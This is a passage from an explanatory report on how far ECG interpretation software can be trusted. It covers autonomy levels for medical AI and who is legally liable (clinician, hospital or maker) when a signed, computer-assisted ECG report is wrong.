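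One in 222 is about 0.5 percent, but with so few ECGs the true rate could be as high as 2.5 percent. A study would need about 3,000 normal readings with no misses to show with reasonable confidence that fewer than one normal reading in 1,000 misses something urgent. Hughes and colleagues also asked whether the tracing would have changed the patient's triage, not whether the patient turned out to have a heart attack.

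They reported that a normal reading was right 99 percent of the time, but this sounds safer than it is because only 1.9 percent of the Swedish patients with chest pain had a blocked artery. A program that printed "normal" on every ECG would have been right about blocked arteries 98.1 percent of the time without finding any. Johnson and colleagues cite 99 percent as a benchmark that guidelines accept for a blood test to rule out heart attacks. The technicians in their study reached 99.1 percent despite missing 44 diagnoses per 1,000 patients.

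Other doctors have started with patients who were harmed or nearly harmed. Litell, Meyers and Smith (2019) described patients with blocked coronary arteries whose ECGs the computer had read as "normal", and argued that emergency doctors should see every triage ECG. McLaren, Meyers and colleagues (2024) searched seven years of emergency STEMI cases for patients whose first ECG the computer had called normal. Such studies show that the error happens, but they can't be used to calculate the risk for a patient whose ECG has just been read as normal.

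Some of these patients also have infarcts that no reader could detect from the first ECG. In the study of infarct patients that GE cites, about 8 percent had a normal first ECG. If the tracing really is normal, a cardiologist will agree with the software, and it takes a blood test or another ECG 15 minutes later to find the infarct.

For people with chest pain, the case for a compulsory human reader still seems good, because a missed diagnosis can be fatal and a doctor has to see them anyway. The case is weaker for healthy adults at a routine check-up, where urgent disease is rare and most of the software's errors are false alarms. Even there, a hospital that no longer had clinicians read every ECG the software labels normal would need them to read a random sample to find out what the software was missing.

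### Assistive, augmentative and autonomous software

In 2022, the American Medical Association added its own scale for how much of the work software does to the CPT billing code book, as Appendix S.

| Level | What the software does | What the physician must do | ECG example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Detects relevant data without analysing them or drawing conclusions | Interpret and report | Marks each heartbeat |
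| Augmentative | Analyses or measures data to give a clinically meaningful output | Interpret and report | Prints "atrial fibrillation" |
| Autonomous | Interprets data and reaches its own conclusions without a physician's involvement at the time | Varies | None that issues a final report |

CPT divides autonomous software further by how hard it is for the physician to intervene. At the lowest level, the software offers a diagnosis or treatment options, and nothing happens until a physician acts. At the middle level, it starts the next step but alerts the physician, who can override it. At the highest level, it starts treatment, and the physician has to take the initiative to stop it.

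The labels on billing codes don't always match what the tools do. *HeartSciences Launches New Version of MyoVista Insights with AI-ECG* (Hodson, 2026) reports that Medicare pays about $136 for "assistive" ECG assessments. One eligible kind of tool detects weak pumping of the heart, which is a conclusion that assistive software isn't supposed to draw. A hospital therefore can't rely on the billing label to decide how much review a tool needs.

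LumineticsCore, formerly IDx-DR, is a truly autonomous device that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. FDA authorised it in 2018, also through the De Novo route. Staff in a general practice take the photographs, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months. No eye doctor reads the images first. In the main trial, which enrolled 900 patients, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) found a sensitivity of 87.2 percent and a specificity of 90.7 percent.

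The device misses about one case of diabetic eye damage in eight. The damage usually develops over years, so a patient whom the device misses will normally have another chance at the next test, whereas the same miss rate would be alarming in an emergency department. Many of these patients would otherwise have had no eye examination at all. The device also answers only one question, while an ordinary ECG reading covers dozens of conditions, some of which can kill within the hour.

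No ECG product appears to be allowed to issue a final diagnostic report on its own in the United States or the European Union. AliveCor's readings remain unconfirmed until a physician reviews them, DeepRhythmAI's need a professional's confirmation, and Queen of Hearts's output is advisory. The Apple Watch comes closer because it reports signs of atrial fibrillation directly to its owner, but Apple instructs users not to act on the result without consulting a professional.

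ECG software does act alone in automated external defibrillators, the devices found in airports and railway stations. A bystander sticks two pads on a person who has collapsed, and a program reads the rhythm and determines whether to allow a shock. Some models deliver it without anyone pressing a button. The premise about timing fails here because the patient would be dead before a cardiologist could read the ECG. The program only has to determine whether the rhythm calls for a shock, and makers have long had demanding accuracy targets. In 1997, an American Heart Association task force recommended that a defibrillator correctly withhold the shock in more than 99 percent of normal rhythms. The device writes no diagnosis for anyone to sign, and if the patient survives, a human reads the first hospital ECG as usual.

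## Who is liable when a signed report is wrong

A patient harmed by a wrong ECG report may have a claim against the clinician, the hospital or the software maker. Her lawyers will probably start with whoever signed the report, because they know that person's name. But the law applies a different test to each defendant, and a signature alone does not establish liability under any of these tests.

### What the patient has to prove

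Claims against clinicians are usually for negligence. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that American and German courts largely share. The doctor must have owed the patient a duty of care and breached it, and the breach must have caused the injury. Courts judge a breach against the standard of care, roughly what a competent doctor would have done in the same circumstances. In the US, a jury usually decides after hearing experts hired by each side. In Germany, the court appoints a medical expert, whose opinion often settles the case.

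A wrong report doesn't prove negligence, because a careful cardiologist can misread a difficult tracing. A cardiologist who signs a report carelessly isn't automatically liable either. The carelessness did not cause the injury if a careful reader would have missed the same error, or if the injury happened before anyone signed.

A hospital is liable for its employees' negligence even if its managers did nothing wrong. Many doctors in American hospitals are not employees, and a claim against the hospital may then depend on whether the patient reasonably believed they were. The hospital can also be negligent itself, for example by leaving a cardiologist too little time to read each ECG or by buying an alert system that nobody on the wards monitors.

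Claims against the maker are usually for product liability, which in the US is mostly state law. The patient generally has to show that the product's design, manufacture or warnings were defective. In a commentary on a case about decision-support software, the law firm Holland & Knight (2018) argued that how accurate people can reasonably expect such a tool to be is not clearly a medical question. A patient suing the maker of an ECG program may therefore need a software expert as well as a cardiologist.

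One misreading is weak evidence of a defect, since every ECG program makes some errors. The patient would also have to show, for example, a practical design change that would have prevented the error, or a known weakness that the maker didn't disclose. The maker will reply that it instructed doctors in the manual to review every reading. It usually can't rely on its FDA clearance alone, because the US Supreme Court held in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that 510(k) clearance does not generally block such claims.

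### The 02:14 case in four variants

In the invented case of the woman with chest pain, the software printed a corrected QT interval of 440 milliseconds, but the true value was 510. The emergency doctor prescribed ondansetron at 02:20, and the cardiologist signed the report at 09:40. The table assumes she later suffers serious harm.

| Variant | Clinician | Hospital | Maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software errs and the cardiologist signs | Liable if a careful cardiologist would have noticed the long QT | Answers for its staff, and for any rushed reading | Liable if the QT measurement was defective |
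| The software is right and the cardiologist overrides it | Liable if no careful cardiologist would have deleted the infarct | Answers for its staff | No obvious claim |
| Treatment begins on the unsigned reading | The emergency doctor, not the cardiologist, is the likely defendant | Answers for its staff, and for poor night cover | Liable if the QT measurement was defective |
| The correction never reaches the ward | Liable if a careful cardiologist would have rung | Liable if its alert system failed | Possibly liable for the original error |

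In the first variant, the cardiologist signs without changing the 440, the ward keeps giving ondansetron, and the patient has a cardiac arrest on Monday afternoon. Her lawyers would need one expert to testify that a careful cardiologist would have checked the QT interval on the tracing, and another to link the arrest to the drug. The cardiologist could point out that many cardiologists fail to recognise a long QT, but a court can still find a common mistake careless. If the arrest had happened at 08:00, the claim against the cardiologist would fail, because signing the report at 09:40 couldn't have caused it.

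In the second variant, the cardiologist still deletes the software's correct diagnosis of an infarct, but nobody orders the ultrasound that revealed the mistake. The patient goes home without long-term treatment and dies of another infarct a year later. The court would ask whether a careful cardiologist could have judged her small Q waves normal. If respectable experts disagree about them, her family may lose even though the software was right.

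In the third variant, the patient has the arrest at 03:00, before the cardiologist has seen the ECG. The claim is therefore against the emergency doctor, whom the court would compare with other emergency doctors working at night. The doctor could say that nobody has time to remeasure every interval on a printout. The patient's lawyers would reply that the maker had warned against acting on an unreviewed reading, and that the doctor's own look at the tracing was the review. The maker could also face a claim despite its warning, because it can easily foresee that doctors will treat patients hours before a cardiologist signs.

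In the fourth variant, the cardiologist corrects the QT interval at 09:40, but nobody tells the ward, and a nurse gives another dose at noon. The signed report is right, and it helps the patient's case because it shows that somebody in the hospital knew of the danger more than two hours before that dose. If the hospital had told its cardiologists to rely on an electronic alert and the log shows that nobody opened it, the hospital would have trouble blaming the cardiologist. Although the software made the first error, a court might decide that the hospital's failure to pass on the correction was the real cause. It could also hold several defendants liable and divide the damages between them.

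### Settlements and one appeal decision

No published decision appears to hold a software maker liable for a misread ECG, or to resolve a case in which a clinician signed the software's mistake. The closest cases mostly ended in settlements, which set no precedent. Much of what is known about them comes from the patients' lawyers, who advertise their successes.

Two settlements resemble the second variant. Pilcher, in *Medical Malpractice Insights*, a newsletter for emergency doctors, describes a man of 34 who arrived with crushing chest pain. The ECG computer reported signs of poor blood supply, but the emergency doctor read the tracing as normal, and the hospital discharged him two days later with a diagnosis of anxiety and stress. He then saw a cardiologist three times, but the cardiologist never looked at the original ECG. About three months after the first visit, he had a massive heart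 attack that left him needing a transplant, but he could not have one because his kidneys had failed. The emergency doctor said he always disregarded the computer because "I have more experience than the EKG computer". Even the defence's expert thought the ECG was abnormal, and the case settled for $6 million before trial.

MichieHamlett's *Computer Interpreted Diagnostics Contradicts Doctors Diagnosis*, an account of the other case by the patient's law firm, describes a man who had chest pain at an urgent care centre. The computer diagnosed the early stages of a heart attack from his ECGs, but a doctor called them a normal variant. The firm recovered $1.7 million. It accepts that a correct computer diagnosis does not prove the doctor committed malpractice, and puts more weight on the doctor's failure to order troponin, a blood test for heart damage that could have resolved the disagreement.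 A doctor who overrides the software is in a much better legal position if they have checked their view another way.

A third settlement, for $2.5 million, involved an unsigned report. Lubin & Meyer's *Fatal Heart Attack Due to Misread EKG*, again an account from the patient's side, states that the report listed an inferior infarct and a serious conduction fault, and that no cardiologist had signed it. A resident read the tracing as showing a milder conduction fault and ordered a routine cardiology referral. The report reads like computer output, but a doctor may have written it.

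The most informative court decision is *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (Alabama Supreme Court, May 2023, reproduced on FindLaw). A 29-year-old man whose father had died of an inherited heart defect went to a family doctors' clinic for heart screening. Staff sent his measurements to HeartWise, whose software classified the results as normal or abnormal. His report listed the ECG as "normal" as interpreted by the medical provider, and the heart ultrasound as within the normal range. One of the doctors had read the ECG himself, but testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound images. A nurse practitioner went through the report with the patient, and seventeen days later he died of a rhythm disturbance caused by hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited thickening of the heart muscle.

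His widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and two doctors. The court rejected her negligence claim against HeartWise because the doctors were responsible for interpreting the tests and making the diagnosis. It accepted that the company was responsible for entering data correctly and for having accurate protocols in its software, but she had not alleged an error in either. The court let her fraud claim over HeartWise's advertising continue. It also revived the negligence claims against the clinic and the doctors, which the lower court had dismissed without a request from the defendants.

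The court did not find that the software or any doctor had misread the ECG, and the widow's own experts disagreed about it. One, a family doctor, agreed that it could be read as normal, while the other, a cardiologist, said the recording was so poor that he would have asked for a new one. The decision therefore still allows a claim that an ECG program's criteria are wrong. But if a patient alleges only a bad interpretation, the maker may have left both the interpretation and the liability for it to the doctor.

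### How mock jurors judge disagreement with AI

Most of the evidence on how juries might treat clinicians who use AI comes from hypothetical cases in radiology. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment published in NEJM AI that June. Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 lay people two cases in which a radiologist had missed something, a brain bleed in one and a chest abnormality in the other. They randomly assigned participants to one of five versions, which differed in whether the radiologist had used AI, whether it had found the abnormality, and whether participants learned its error rate. The university gives these results for the brain bleed:

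| What participants learned | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist had no AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and a stated share of its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time, but participants judged it much more harshly when the AI had been right. An AI that made the same mistake offered the radiologist little protection, since half of the participants still sided with the patient. A cardiologist who signs a false "normal" therefore can't count on a jury to accept the AI's reading as a defense.

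Bernstein explains the effect of the error rates by saying that people assume AI is perfect until someone corrects them. This makes sense for a radiologist who contradicted the AI, but less sense for one who agreed with it, because learning that the AI makes mistakes should make its agreement a poorer excuse. Perhaps participants who saw the error rates thought that a bleed missed by a usually reliable AI must have been hard to see.

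Accuracy figures for individual findings could matter a great deal in an ECG case. For example, a doctor who had dismissed one of AliveCor's warnings of high-degree heart block would want the jury to know that few such warnings were correct in one of the company's tests.

A 2026 follow-up tested whether a radiologist's workflow affected how mock jurors assigned blame. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75 percent blamed a radiologist who had looked at the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, and 53 percent blamed one who had looked twice. If ECG readers are judged similarly, reading each tracing before and after seeing the software's answer could reduce a cardiologist's legal risk even if it didn't affect accuracy. AJMC (2026) cautions that the experiment can't predict real outcomes, and that nobody yet knows whether a second look helps when the AI has missed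 the abnormality.

The pattern is more even for treatment decisions. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 American adults a case in which an AI system recommended a standard or non-standard chemotherapy dose, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 American and 1,358 German lay people, and with 248 German physicians standing in for court-appointed experts. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

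| AI's advice and doctor's decision | US lay people | German lay people |
|---|---|---|
| Standard care, accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 |
| Standard care, rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 |
| Non-standard care, accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 |
| Non-standard care, rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 |

The German physicians also rated doctors higher for accepting standard advice (6.03) than for rejecting it (5.31). All three groups rated accepting and rejecting non-standard advice about equally, although the test for equality could have missed a modest difference. Even the lowest-rated decision scored above the midpoint of 4, so participants on average thought a careful doctor could have made it.

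The radiology experiments are closer to ECG reading because they involve a diagnosis. But both tested only missed abnormalities, so they don't show how jurors would treat a doctor who accepted a false AI reading of atrial fibrillation and prescribed blood thinners that caused a bleed.

### What the medical boards expect

American doctors also answer to the state medical boards that license them. A board can't award compensation, but it can discipline a doctor even if the patient wasn't harmed. In April 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, to which these boards belong, adopted *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*. The report calls the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and says boards should hold physicians accountable for any harm.

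FSMB expects doctors to have a reason for following AI advice and to document their reason for departing from it. Following the advice without a reason may fall short of the standard of care, even if the patient does well. Under FSMB's policy, failing to apply human judgement to an AI output violates professional duty, so a cardiologist who signed 60 AI readings without opening any tracing could face discipline even if all 60 were right. A doctor who ignored every printed reading on principle would also risk discipline, although some of the British doctors whom Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues interviewed had learned to do this.

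FSMB would not ban "black box" tools, whose workings are too complex for people to follow, but it expects the doctor to offer a reasonable interpretation of how the tool reached its output. That is hard when the tool reports a hidden condition, though the doctor could at least explain why they did or didn't order an ultrasound.

The report is not binding, as the legal news site JD Supra points out, so each board decides what to adopt. The New Mexico Medical Board (2025) says it will continue to hold doctors responsible for the care they provide when they use AI. The federation is now revisiting the subject. FSMB's *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026) says the group will draft recommendations or model guidelines, with particular attention to AI that works with little or no direct supervision by a physician. A rule that holds the physician responsible is difficult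 to apply if no physician took part.

### Europe's new rules on defective products

Patients in the European Union will find it easier to sue makers under the new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after that date, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The 1985 rules will therefore still cover many ECG programs already in use. A substantial update could bring an older program under the new rules, because the directive's preamble treats software changed in this way as newly marketed.

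The directive treats software as a product, which had long been disputed. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) lists embedded and stand-alone software, online services and AI systems among the products the directive covers. Liability is strict, so the patient doesn't have to prove the maker was careless, but she does have to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it.

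A patient would find it nearly impossible to prove a defect in a deep-learning model without the maker's records. Under Article 9, a patient who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The woman in the invented case might ask for the test results on QT measurement, earlier complaints about it and the changes between versions. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who sees the documents.

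Article 10 then eases the burden of proof. As the legal site Mondaq explains, the court presumes a defect in three situations:

- The maker refuses to disclose relevant evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction in normal use causes the damage.

The maker can rebut any of these presumptions. The third would probably cover a program that printed "normal sinus rhythm" for a detached electrode, but not one that misjudged the end of a faint T wave. In harder cases, the court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that it is likely.

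Under Article 13 of the directive, a maker's liability to the patient does not shrink because someone else's act or omission also contributed to the damage. If the QT measurement was defective and the cardiologist carelessly signed it, the maker could owe the patient full compensation and would have to recover a share from the cardiologist or the hospital under national law. The maker can still argue that the program was not defective because it was sold for use with a reviewer.

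The directive doesn't cover negligence claims against doctors, and it normally doesn't apply to hospitals that only use a product. But it treats anyone who develops a product for their own use as a manufacturer, so a hospital that builds its own ECG model may be liable as one. The European Commission also proposed a law to make negligence claims involving AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

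### Who should carry the blame

Critics say that requiring a clinician's signature shifts blame to the person with the least power over the software. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a review of the field's legal and ethical rules, says that traditional doctrine places liability squarely on clinicians, while AI's opacity makes it hard to establish what caused an error. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology* says that courts in Britain and Ireland have seemed reluctant to hold developers liable because the clinician makes the final decision. A maker can encourage this reluctance by requiring clinician review in its instructions, without testing whether the reviewer can catch the program's mistakes.

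Doctors are split on who should be liable. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41 percent of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41 percent favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. It also cites a survey of breast-imaging specialists in which more than 52 percent named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress.

Those who defend holding the signing doctor liable argue that patients should not have to work out which organisation's system failed before anyone will answer their questions. A named doctor can explain the error and, in a bad enough case, lose their licence. Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues did not ask patients, but the clinicians they interviewed generally thought patients wanted to know that clinicians, not a computer, were responsible for the outcome. Defenders also argue that doctors review ECGs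 more seriously if they can be sued for missing something.

The argument about serious review is the weaker of the two. Most of the software's readings are right, most errors do no lasting harm, and few injured patients sue, so a cardiologist could sign unread ECGs for years without facing a claim. If jurors punish doctors mainly for rejecting warnings that prove correct, fear of a lawsuit may also lead doctors to leave every warning in the report, including the false infarct warnings that an over-read is supposed to remove.

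The argument for a named doctor is much better, but it doesn't require that doctor to pay for mistakes. In England, a state-backed scheme pays negligence claims against NHS hospitals and their staff, while the General Medical Council can still discipline the individual doctor. A similar division would suit ECG software. The clinician would be accountable for failing to look at the tracing or to ring the ward, and the hospital and the software's maker would pay for errors that a careful reader was unlikely to catch.

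Deciding whether a cardiologist was negligent would require evidence of what a careful reader can catch. A hospital could get that evidence by planting known errors in its worklists. If its cardiologists caught only half of the planted errors, it would be hard to call one of them negligent for missing a real one. But the result would also show that the hospital knew how many errors were getting through, so its lawyers might well advise against the test.
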